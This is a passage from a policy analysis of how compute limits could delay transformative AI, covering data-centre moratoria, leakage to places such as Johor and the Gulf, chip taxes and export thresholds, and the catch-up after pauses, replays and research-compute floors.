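AI compute would probably move more slowly than Bitcoin mining did. The ban closed mining sites but left the machines intact, and they can run in a shipping container with cheap power and an ordinary internet connection. AI servers need liquid cooling, fast links between thousands of chips and a far more reliable power supply. Bitcoin miners also have a built-in incentive to replace lost capacity, because the puzzles get easier when miners drop out and everyone who remains earns more. The incentive is weaker in the AI market, where a shortage of compute raises rents for whoever can still supply it.

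### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres were using about 7 percent of its electricity. It ended the pause in January 2022 but kept permits scarce, and in 2023 it allotted only about 80 megawatts to four operators. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had roughly 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 it had well over 1,000 megawatts, including sites still under construction or only planned. Singapore had a little more than 1,000 megawatts in operation, built up over decades.

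Johor gained far more capacity than Singapore could plausibly have added in those years, so the pause cannot explain all of the growth. Land and power are also cheaper in Johor, demand for AI was rising, and Chinese companies wanted places to use American chips. Singapore's refusals probably led the first projects to choose Johor, and later ones followed because it already had the power lines and experienced suppliers and officials they needed. If that is right, a temporary restriction can cause a permanent move. The move to Johor took years, however, while the miners relocated within months.

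### The American moratoria of 2026

Many American communities have restricted data centres, mainly because of electricity bills, water and noise. Nearly 500 had paused them by October, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reports that voters in 13 states decided 53 local ballot measures on data centres through November and favoured limits in 52. Some places are now extending their pauses. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

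States have moved more cautiously. Maine's legislature voted in April to pause data center projects over 20 megawatts, but the measure never became law (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause, lasting one year, on 14 July. By then lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026). A stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in early December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

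The state bills listed in the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* differ widely in the size of site they cover. Virginia's starts at 1 megawatt and Vermont's at 100. At the average power use of the world's AI chips, a site just under Vermont's threshold could hold nearly 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's large site at Horinger holds.

These measures have so far removed very little compute. SemiAnalysis checked the moratoria project by project and found that, of about 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas outside the Texas pause, only 2.3 were likely to be delayed (reported in Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). The rest were unaffected because the rules did not apply to their site, permit or timing. Location explains some of this, since most bans are in metropolitan areas while more of the new facilities are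 going to rural ones (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

SemiAnalysis expects the world to add over 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. If AI chips are spread evenly across that capacity, the three late projects hold less than 5 percent of the year's new compute. Losing all of the projects' compute would delay transformative AI by less than a week. *R* is so small here that leakage barely matters.

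Texas could change that. On 21 September its governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data-centre permits until the grid operator had audited the projects waiting for a connection, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026). The freeze was incomplete from the start, and two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). Still, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) calls a prolonged Texas freeze the biggest single risk to American construction. Builders have already started about three-quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027, but most of the 2028 capacity is still only planned.

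A federal pause on data center construction would leave developers no other state to move to, so any leakage would be to other countries. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for one, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has endorsed the idea, though most congressional Democrats have not. Unlike a tax or cap on chips, a pause would let developers put faster chips into existing buildings. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* objects that slower construction does not reduce demand for computing power. That is a good reason to expect leakage, but meeting the demand abroad still requires finding sites with electricity.

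### Closing the exits

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would block American companies from building data centres overseas or put a "tremendous tax" on those that do. He wanted to keep the industry at home, but if the US also taxed chips domestically, such a levy would stop American developers from escaping the chip tax by moving.

The Carnegie figures suggest that the levy would have to take nearly $1.8 billion from each 100-megawatt site in the Emirates to remove a developer's reason to leave the United States. Before the war with Iran, such a site was worth about $350 million, or 3.5 percent, more than an American one. An American server tax of 100 percent would widen the gap by $1.4 billion.

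Trump had not yet discussed the levy with officials, and Bragg notes that only Congress can impose federal taxes. American companies also need some foreign sites for reliability and to comply with local data laws. The larger loophole is that a Gulf company could build the data centre and rent it to an American laboratory. The levy would have to cover rented compute too, and it still could not apply to a foreign laboratory.

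Export conditions would reach further. The United States could extend its existing controls on Nvidia's chips and license sales only to countries that impose the same tax or cap. A country that refused would then get no chips, rather than cheap ones. The withdrawn rule of January 2025 shows that officials can at least draft limits country by country. But enforcing them would require monitoring chip shipments across every border, and smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips into China.

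### Taxing at the source

The alternative is to collect the tax where the chips are made. If the tax is charged where chips are installed, buyers can avoid it by installing them in a country without the tax. A tax charged at the factory is included in the price whether the chips go to Texas, Johor or Abu Dhabi, so moving the data centre doesn't avoid it. Renting chips abroad doesn't avoid it either, because the foreign owner has paid the same tax, and smuggled chips were taxed when they were first sold.

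The remaining leakage is to chip factories outside the tax, which are much harder to expand than data centres. If the United States, with 75 of every 100 units of compute, halved its own by taxing data centres, other countries could make up the whole loss by hosting 2.5 times as much as before. If Taiwan, which makes about 90 of every 100 of the most advanced chips, halved its output through a tax at the factory, other manufacturers would have to increase theirs 5.5-fold, from 10 to 55, to make up the loss. Chip factories also take longer to build than data centres, so a tax at the factory leaks less than a tax on data centres, and the leakage happens later.

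Most countries do the opposite with ordinary sales taxes, exempting exports and taxing imports so that their own producers stay competitive abroad. A chip tax designed that way would exempt every chip exported to a country without the tax. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably one reason the US government collects its 25 percent charge on chips bound for China as an import tariff. As long as most advanced chips come from Taiwan, only Taiwan can impose a true source tax on them.

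If Taiwan imposed a 100 percent tax on AI chips and buyers' budgets stayed fixed, half of what they spend on chips would go to the Taiwanese government. But TSMC would lose orders, and Nvidia would lose about half its sales. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defence, so it would be unlikely to act without American consent, which might require sharing the revenue.

A tax on chip production would need agreement from only five governments, whereas a tax on data centres would need it from every country with spare electricity. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States make the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have the advanced factories. The five could also hold one another to the agreement, since a member that dropped the tax to attract orders would still need machines from the others to build more factories.

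Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to form a similar group for a different purpose, to keep the world's AI infrastructure on their territory. They say the aim isn't to speed up construction overall, but they don't propose slowing it either, and much of their advice is about getting data centres connected faster. A coalition formed to win a race with China would have to change its priorities before it taxed its own chips.

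### Does slowing the leader slow the followers?

Opponents of an American pause fear leakage to China. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told reporters that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer American methods to use or steal. In the leakage formula, this effect would make part of *L* negative.

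The group estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If closing that gap took 12 months, Chinese developers would be progressing at one-third to two-thirds of their present speed. On this view, the rest of their present speed comes from following American developers.

This is the group's judgement and isn't based on measurement, and China's present lag doesn't show how much of its progress comes from copying. A year may also be too long, because American models and methods would not disappear in a halt. A follower could go on copying them and would slow down only as it ran out of things to copy. But American companies keep their best models and many of their methods to themselves, and better security would put more of them out of reach.

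If the argument is right, the leader can go slowly for longer before it is overtaken, but a mild American tax still does not delay transformative AI any further, because a follower that slips by the same two months is still behind. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic limits can delay transformative AI by at most a year or so if China does not regulate too, and that an international agreement could delay it by years or even decades. The limit of a year is partly political, because the group expects the United States to speed up again once China threatens to overtake it. If the United States stayed halted and China continued at half its present speed, the delay would keep growing after China took the lead, but an American government is unlikely to want a delay that leaves China ahead.

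## Switching to other chips and other chip designers

A tax collected at the factory still applies when buyers move their data centres abroad, but officials have to decide which chips it covers. Untaxed chips become cheaper by comparison, which gives developers a reason to buy them and designers a reason to make more of them.

### A tax on GPUs alone

Custom accelerators already make up nearly half of the AI chips that designers ship. *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, forecasts almost 26 million chips for 2027, and its growth rates imply that share for 2026.

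| Designer | Share of AI chips shipped, 2026 | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 49% | 35% |
| AMD and other GPU designers | 5% | 6% |
| Google | 22% | 31% |
| Amazon and other designers of custom accelerators | 24% | 28% |

These shares count chips, and Nvidia's chips are faster on average. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 implies that the average Nvidia chip equals 3.9 H100s, while Google's seventh-generation TPU equals 2.3. Nvidia ships about twice as many chips as Google this year, but nearly four times as much compute if the forecast is right and Google's chips match that TPU on average. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent.

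Amazon had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but Epoch AI counts one and a half of them as equal to one H100. The total is therefore about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly 5 percent of all the AI compute sold by then.

Google is quickly catching up with Nvidia. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts that TPU servers will make up over 40 percent of AI servers shipped in 2027, more than Nvidia's. Meta also plans to install many more of its own chips next year, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

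If a tax on GPUs halved their sales in 2027 and nobody switched to other chips, the world would lose about a fifth of that year's AI chips and a somewhat larger share of that year's compute. If the tax kept compute a fifth below the laissez-faire trajectory, the simple formula would give a delay of about a month. The delay at the frontier might be even shorter, because two of the leading developers could continue largely untaxed. Google DeepMind trains on TPUs, and Anthropic is the main user of Trainium2 and also rents TPUs.

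### Could Bitmain win the untaxed market?

A company can design an AI chip without first learning to design a GPU, as the forum participant who brought up Bitmain pointed out. Google and Amazon did, and Peddie counts 108 AI chip companies in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*. But he expects only about 25 of them to survive until 2030, so designing a chip is evidently much easier than selling it in volume.

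The argument about untaxed countries works only if the tax applies to Nvidia's sales there but not to a newcomer's. If governments tax chips where buyers install them, Nvidia's GPUs are untaxed in those countries too, so the newcomer has no tax advantage. A US tax on American designers' worldwide sales could give it one, but a tax on TSMC's output would not unless the newcomer used another manufacturer.

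China is the closest thing to a test, since Nvidia now has almost no data-centre sales there. Local designers do fill the gap, but analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Huawei and Cambricon, which were already making AI chips, to gain most.

Designing Bitcoin mining chips is poor preparation for designing AI chips. A mining chip repeats one short calculation and needs hardly any memory, whereas an AI chip must constantly fetch weights from memory and exchange results with other chips. Bitmain would have had some relevant experience, because it also made machines for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose mining did depend on memory. But Huawei's experience suggests that getting enough memory and factory capacity is harder than designing the chip.

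### Chips that nobody sells

A sales tax is calculated from a price, and a company that makes chips for its own data centres may never set one. Google's TPUs would be easier to tax because Google buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a finished product and orders the chips from TSMC. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, so it does more of the work itself and pays its outside design partners much less.

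Even where there is an invoice, a percentage tax on it favours custom chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU, and it cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. An H100 sold for roughly $25,000 in 2025. A 100 percent tax would therefore add $25,000 to the cost of an H100's worth of compute from Nvidia, about $6,000 from Amazon and about $5,200 from Google. (Nvidia's newer chips are cheaper per operation, which narrows the gap.)

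Tax authorities already assess prices that no market has set, for instance when one branch of a multinational sells to another. For chips they could start from production cost, as Epoch AI does for the TPU. It adds up the processor, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and the circuit board with its assembly and testing, which comes to between $4,600 and $5,500. It then applies a profit margin:

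assessed price = production cost / (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make has a price of $12,500 if the margin is 60 percent, about what Epoch AI thinks Broadcom earns. But at a margin of 75 percent, close to Nvidia's, the same formula gives a Trainium2 a price of $16,000, or $24,000 per H100-equivalent, and most of Amazon's tax advantage over the H100 disappears.

Market prices will soon be available as a check on assessed values. According to DIGITIMES's *誰與Google、聯發科爭鋒ASIC？* (2026), Amazon is building a business that sells Trainium to outside customers, as Google already does with the TPU. Both mainly offer complete racks instead of single processors, so an assessor would still have to work out how much of the price is for the chips.

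Officials would need access to the companies' books, because outside estimates of chip prices and quantities can be far off. Published estimates of the TPU's price range from $8,000 to $13,000, and Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, 1.8 times the figure Amazon later disclosed. Officials would have few companies to inspect, since five own most of the world's AI compute.

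A simpler solution is to charge a fixed amount per H100-equivalent. A charge of $5,000 would add $11,500 to the cost of a seventh-generation TPU and about $3,300 to the cost of a Trainium2, whatever the companies paid for them. The government would only have to know how many chips there are and how fast they run. A cap on H100-equivalents wouldn't depend on price either.

### Nvidia's chips for China

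When the United States first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022, it required a licence only for chips that exceeded both of two limits. The first was on the speed of the links between chips. The second was on what the rules now call total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. The second limit was 4,800, about 30 percent of an H100's score of 16,000.

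By the end of that month, Nvidia was shipping a chip that complied. The A800 was an A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, with its links to other chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with slower links. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers paid about as much for these chips as other customers paid for the originals, which suggests that the slower links reduced the chips' value only a little. The two models brought in around 20 percent of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until late 2023.

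The Commerce Department took a year to respond. According to a guide to the new rules by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the department concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the link-speed test. This blocked the A800 and H800, along with chips from other companies. SemiAnalysis lists Intel's Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 and AMD's MI250X and MI300 among them.

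With only a speed limit left, buyers could have got around it by linking many slower chips. Officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600, but that alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. So they added a second measure, performance density, the processing score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Modern chips do more in less space, so a high density separates them from old ones. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. Intermediate chips needed only an expedited licence to go to China.

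A company can't avoid the rule by mounting several small chips on one circuit board, because officials add up their scores, but it could put each chip on a separate board. Chips that score just under 1,600 are exempt at any density, and ten of them match one H100 on paper, though ten boards with their own memory and links would cost far more and work less well.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which it began shipping in February 2024. On its published specifications, the chip scored about 2,370, just below a threshold of 2,400, and its density was also low enough to avoid a licence. It sold for around $12,000 and brought in about 13 percent of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until April 2025, when it began to require a licence.

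H20 buyers paid about three times as much per operation as H100 buyers, so the H20 was a much worse deal than the A800 for training, though less so for running finished models. Under the simple formula, losing two-thirds of compute causes a delay of a little over five months. A performance limit can therefore work even when companies design chips right up to it, if it restricts the kind of performance buyers need.

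The January 2026 rule that opened the way for the H200 makes this harder, because a chip designed only for China can't qualify for case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits that review to chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users.

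A worldwide limit could not copy that last condition, because there would be no unrestricted home market to compare with. But it could avoid most thresholds by applying the same charge to every operation per second, so that designers would gain nothing by keeping a chip just below a threshold. Officials would still need one low threshold to exempt phones and laptops.

### Consumer hardware

That exemption leaves some fast chips untaxed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores above 4,800, so on paper it has at least 30 percent of an H100's speed. US officials treat gaming cards more leniently. They decide whether a chip is for data centres by looking at features such as high-speed connectors and at the company's marketing, and a designer can change both. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), the January 2026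 tariff instead exempts chips by use, including gaming and personal computing. Someone therefore has to check where the chips end up.

A developer would need nearly 6 million such cards to match the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The cards would still be a poor substitute because each holds only 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so just storing one copy takes nine cards.

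Training across machines in different homes or offices is even harder, because they have to combine the adjustments each has calculated over slower connections. Sending 200 gigabytes takes about four seconds over a fast data-centre link and more than four hours over a 100-megabit home connection. Researchers have trained usable models this way by compressing the adjustments and letting each machine work alone for many steps before sharing them. But according to Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips in several locations.

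If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, a scattered run a thousand times smaller than today's frontier runs could match the models those runs produce in five and a half years, or sooner if scattered runs also grow.

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. No one could assemble that many in secret. But Plan A does treat an economic boom that multiplies production of these devices as a risk. If production looked likely to reach about twice today's level, the plan would cap it with tradable permits, have designers alter consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or cap only the chips that haven't been altered. Without a boom, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

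The estimate covers average devices, and gaming cards are much faster. A cap on AI chips would also free factory capacity to make more gaming cards, which a company could buy openly. Counting the fastest gaming cards as AI chips from the start would therefore be sensible, even though it would annoy people who only want to play games.

### The same factories and memory

Switching chip designs does little to increase the total supply of compute, because nearly all designs depend on the same suppliers. TSMC makes the custom chips of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. DIGITIMES expects shortages in 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, complex circuit boards, the substrates that chips sit on, and the special glass cloth used in those substrates. Makers of GPUs and custom accelerators compete for all of these.

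Because GPUs and other AI chips share inputs such as memory and wafers, a tax on those inputs would limit compute more effectively than a tax on GPUs alone. If Nvidia orders less because of a GPU tax, Google can use the spare capacity for TPUs, and the world's compute barely falls. If a government limits memory or wafers instead, a new chip design can change who gets them but not how many are available. The design can still get more compute from each wafer, but designers try to do that anyway.

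A new chip designer could have a first chip fairly soon. Google designed and installed its original TPU in about 15 months, although that chip used ordinary memory and could only run models that were already trained. Producing chips in large numbers takes much longer. Meta and Microsoft have chip programmes and plenty of money, but at the end of 2025 they were still producing far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

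To supply a tenth of the AI chips forecast for 2027, a newcomer would need 2.6 million. If each carried as much high-bandwidth memory as an H200 (141 gigabytes, at $10 to $20 a gigabyte), the memory alone would cost $4 billion to $7 billion. The newcomer would also be bidding against established customers. DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) reports that TPU orders are now large enough to put Google consistently among its suppliers' top three customers.

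Success on that scale would only partly offset a limit. Suppose a cap halves the world's compute, and a designer outside the cap adds back a tenth of the compute that would exist without regulation. Developers would then have 60 percent of that unregulated total instead of 50 percent, and the delay would fall from 3.4 months to 2.5. To add much more, the designer would need factories and memory plants that the cap does not cover, and those take years to build.

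### What to count

Officials could define a covered chip by its operations per second, its memory bandwidth, the wafer area it uses or the high-bandwidth memory it contains.

| What officials count | Main ways round it | What it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | Small chips below the exemption, false declarations | Fast gaming cards, scientific computers |
| Memory bandwidth | Memory built into the processor itself | Scientific computers, some network equipment |
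| Area of advanced wafers | Older factories, more operations per square millimetre | Phones, laptops and most other modern electronics |
| High-bandwidth memory shipped | Slower memory, memory built into the processor | Scientific computers, some network equipment |

Operations come closest to what a government wants to limit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls them the most useful measure, but warns that a chip's real performance can differ from its specification. Operations are also hard to verify at the factory. CSET reports that chip factories lack the technology to screen incoming designs for processing performance or density, so they mostly rely on what customers tell them. An independent laboratory can test finished chips, and the January 2026 rule allows it to test a sample from each batch.

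Wafer area and memory are much easier to check, because factories must measure both to bill their customers. A charge on area also gives designers no reason to slow a chip down. The H20, from the same family as the H100, needed about as much silicon, so the charge would have been about the same for both. Of the four measures, area is the hardest for designers to avoid, since every chip needs silicon. But a charge on all advanced wafers would raise the price of nearly every new phone, and exempting phones would require officials to identify the AI chips after all.

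Memory shipped is the better choice for the next few years. Three companies supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory, almost every leading AI chip uses it, and consumer devices generally don't. Designers could respond by using less of it. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia is already considering versions of its coming Rubin Ultra chip with less memory because of the shortage. Some chips use no high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei is fitting slower memory to half of this year's output. These changes make a chip worse at running large models, but a high enough tax would make them worthwhile.

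To close that route, officials could add a charge on operations for fast chips that use other kinds of memory. They could also build on a US requirement, in place since 2023, that a factory investigate when a customer's product combines high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors.

A memory charge would unintentionally hit buyers of scientific computers, which use the same memory to model the weather or new materials. A government could refund these buyers, but it would be harder to correct the uneven burden on AI chips themselves. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100 but 76 percent more memory, so its buyer would pay a 76 percent higher charge for the same operations. The extra memory is most useful for serving customers, so the charge would fall more heavily on everyday use of AI than on the training runs it was meant to delay.

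## How long the delay lasts and what happens when a limit ends

Taxes and caps on chips raise the cost of everyday AI services as well as frontier training. A government could instead let companies buy as many chips as they want but restrict how they use them, for example by banning large training runs for a year. A use limit takes effect immediately because it covers the chips already in data centres. But companies keep installing chips while it lasts, and when it ends they can switch all of them to research, which undoes part of the delay.

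### What builds up under a limit

An overhang is the unused potential that builds up while a limit is in force. Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for one year and change nothing else. Over that year, physical compute grows 3.3-fold and methods improve 3.5-fold, so when the ban ends, developers have almost 12 times today's effective compute and can start the same training run they would have started without a ban. The ban delays a milestone due during that year until shortly after the year ends, but it hardly delays one due in two years.

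Suppose governments halt chip production for a year but let companies use their chips freely. Only algorithms can pile up unused, and few do, because developers apply better methods to their existing chips as soon as they find them. The exceptions are methods that help only in runs too large for those chips. If compute then resumes its old growth rate, developers stay behind by a year of chip growth, which is a lasting delay of about 6 months under the simple formula. The chip shortage may also mean developers find fewer new methods, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

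Factories can also create an overhang. If chipmakers kept expanding during the halt, they could afterwards deliver as many AI chips each year as they would have made without it. One year after the halt, the world would have only about 21 percent less compute than without it, and the delay would have shrunk from six months to about one. Few chipmakers would expand that fast without AI customers, but a short halt with a known end date might not stop work on factories already under construction. If that work does stop, recovery is slow. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year of lead time. At that rate, making up a lost year of growth would add about six months.

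Some people would therefore rather restrict chips than their use. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, favoured heavy restrictions on chip supply while algorithms continue to improve more slowly, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. The commenter guessed that this alone would often cause a delay of 15 to 30 years. For a milestone that needs a thousand times today's effective compute, a complete freeze causes a delay that long if β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is between about 0.3 and 0.4. That is plausible while people do the research, but probably too optimistic once AI systems do most of it.

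### A one-year pause

Gan's progress law can be used to calculate how much of the delay from a pause remains after the catch-up that follows. In Gan's scenario, an unrestricted laboratory takes 18 months to get from fully automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts. Its compute doubles every six months, which doubles its research speed every year, so its total research effort after *t* months is proportional to 2<sup>*t*/12</sup> − 1.

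A pause of *p* months at the start forgoes the effort the laboratory would have supplied in those months, which it has to make up later. The period therefore ends in month *T*, where

2<sup>*T*/12</sup> = 2<sup>18/12</sup> + 2<sup>*p*/12</sup> − 1

With a 12-month pause, *T* is 23.2 months, a delay of only 5.2 months, because the laboratory returns with four times as many chips and finishes in 11 months instead of 18. If no chips arrive during the pause, the laboratory resumes where it stopped and the delay is the full 12 months.

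| Length of pause | Delay if no chips arrive | Delay if chips accumulate | Time from the end of the pause to the final milestone, if chips accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months | 14 months |
| 1 year | 12 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 3 years | 36 months | 22 months | 4 months |
| 5 years | 60 months | 43 months | 1 month |

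However long the pause lasts, catching up can recover at most 18 months, because that is how long the period would have lasted without the pause. Most of the delay from a long pause therefore remains, but progress afterwards is extremely fast. After a five-year pause, the laboratory makes 18 months' worth of progress in one month. That case assumes that compute grows about a thousandfold during the pause, which is hard to believe if frontier research has stopped.

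A halt in chip production causes more delay than a research pause of the same length. If production stops for the first year while research continues, the period ends 7 months late, compared with 5 months for a year-long research pause. This assumes that the factories do not catch up, so the laboratory permanently loses a year of chip growth.

A government can also keep the full year of delay by limiting research after the pause. After a year, the laboratory has four times the compute, so one eighth of it does the work that half of it would have done before. If the laboratory may use only that share, it follows its original path exactly 12 months late. Gan calls this a replay. In general, after a delay of *p* months the required share is

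new research share = old research share × 2<sup>−*p*/6</sup>

The remaining compute can go to customers or to safety research. In Gan's version, the laboratory spends the whole first year on safety and then replays its development. If safety research afterwards takes only its usual 5 percent, customers lose 4.7 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

A replay gets harder to enforce as the pause gets longer. After a five-year pause, a laboratory would be allowed to use only about 0.05 percent of its compute for research. If it secretly used 0.2 percent, its research would go twice as fast as permitted, and inspectors would have to find that small excess among ordinary customer work.

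### Rules for research compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes several limits on how companies use compute. One, meant as a stopgap, would have them use all of it to serve customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, but companies might generate training data in advance, and their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

A more lasting option is to require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, called compute floors. At least 70 percent would go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Regulators often can't tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then be paying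 for work its rivals could use. The group would start the safety floor at about 5 percent and raise it if the system worked. It would also ban companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data, so that outside customers couldn't do research for them.

Under Gan's law, cutting the research share from 50 percent to 5 percent delays the end of the 18-month period by 15 months. The delay falls to 10 months if safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes. The delay also depends on where the safety compute comes from. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that if the compute is taken from customers, every capability arrives on its usual date. A safety floor by itself may therefore cause no delay.

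Another rule would let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback by which better AI produces better AI, with the largest effect when that feedback is strong. Gan finds that a 21-month lag delays the end by a year. Under the same mathematical relationship, a nine-month lag gives a delay of nearly 8 months.

If governments could run it well, the AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that sets a maximum risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk. The delay under such a rule depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. In Gan's simulations, a limit chosen to cause a 12-month delay causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive as expected, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive.

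In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, Felipe Calero proposes a hard cap on research compute, with a progressive tax on compute use below the cap. Calero targets all research compute because final training runs use only about a tenth of research and development compute, according to an estimate for one laboratory in one year. A limit on final runs alone would leave companies free to improve their methods. Companies could raise their cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely.

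Calero gives no delay in months, but the earlier results from Gan's law also apply here. The delay is 14 months if the cap freezes research compute for the whole period, and about 5 months if it halves the growth of research compute. A cap on the amount is also stricter than a floor on shares, because a company restricted to using 5 percent of its chips for research can still speed up that research by buying more chips.

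The next table also shows how long a laboratory spends in the upper half of Gan's capability scale. An unrestricted laboratory crosses that half in the last three months.

| Rule | Delay to the end of the period | Time in the upper half of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | 2.9 months |
| One-year research pause at the start | 5 months | 2.1 months |
| One-year research pause at the halfway point | 11 months | 13.5 months, including the pause |
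| One-year pause at the start, then a replay | 12 months | 2.9 months |
| One-year halt in chip production at the start | 7 months | 4.0 months |
| Compute floors, with safety work helping capabilities | 10 months | 3.7 months |
| Nine-month lag on research models | 8 months | 6.0 months |
| Research compute frozen throughout | 14 months | 7.6 months |

All these figures inherit Gan's assumed elasticity and compute growth, so the order of the rules is more informative than the exact months.

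### Pausing too early

Calero argues that delay is most valuable in what he calls a critical window, when AI is close to dangerous capabilities but has not reached them. Researchers can then experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and AI can help with safety work. A six-month pause that ends before this window only postpones the window. Because of the overhang, developers may then pass through it faster than they would have without the pause.

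The table supports this argument if we treat the upper half of Gan's scale as the window. A year-long pause at the start delays the end by 5 months but shortens the time in the upper half from 2.9 months to 2.1. The same pause at the halfway point adds more than 10 months to the upper half. Compute floors also cause most of their delay outside this window, adding less than a month to it. The nine-month lag causes less total delay than the floors but doubles the time in the upper half.

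However, a government would need to know when the window begins, and might not recognise the window even once inside it. Calero therefore prefers limits that begin before the likely window, let capabilities rise slowly and last until further preparation brings little benefit. He accepts that a complete pause could be better if danger appears suddenly or without warning. An early pause also has benefits that aren't measured by time in the window, since it can give governments time to write rules or train inspectors, and companies time to secure their models against theft.

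The longer a limit lasts, the larger the overhang becomes, which makes the limit harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries could do it, and the reward for breaking the rules grows.

But a long limit may also weaken investment in chips. Calero says that if new models improve slowly, companies have less reason to buy hardware, and chipmakers learn less from making it. A six-month pause is too short to have this effect, but a five-year limit might. If compute growth halved during a five-year research pause, progress that would have taken 18 months would take about five months after the pause, instead of one month. Calero is unsure how strong the effect would be, since chips are already scarce. If floors required 70 percent of compute to go to customers, demand for chips could stay high for years.

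A fast catch-up may be no more dangerous than ordinary progress. Gan separates the danger of operating a powerful model, which grows with time, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. In a version where safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the laboratory spends less time at the most dangerous levels. This result assumes that a step is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. If haste leads to mistakes, the catch-up could add risk. The AI Futures Project worries about a very fast takeoff after an agreement collapses, so Plan A lets each country destroy the other's chips.

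### The time left to answer a breach

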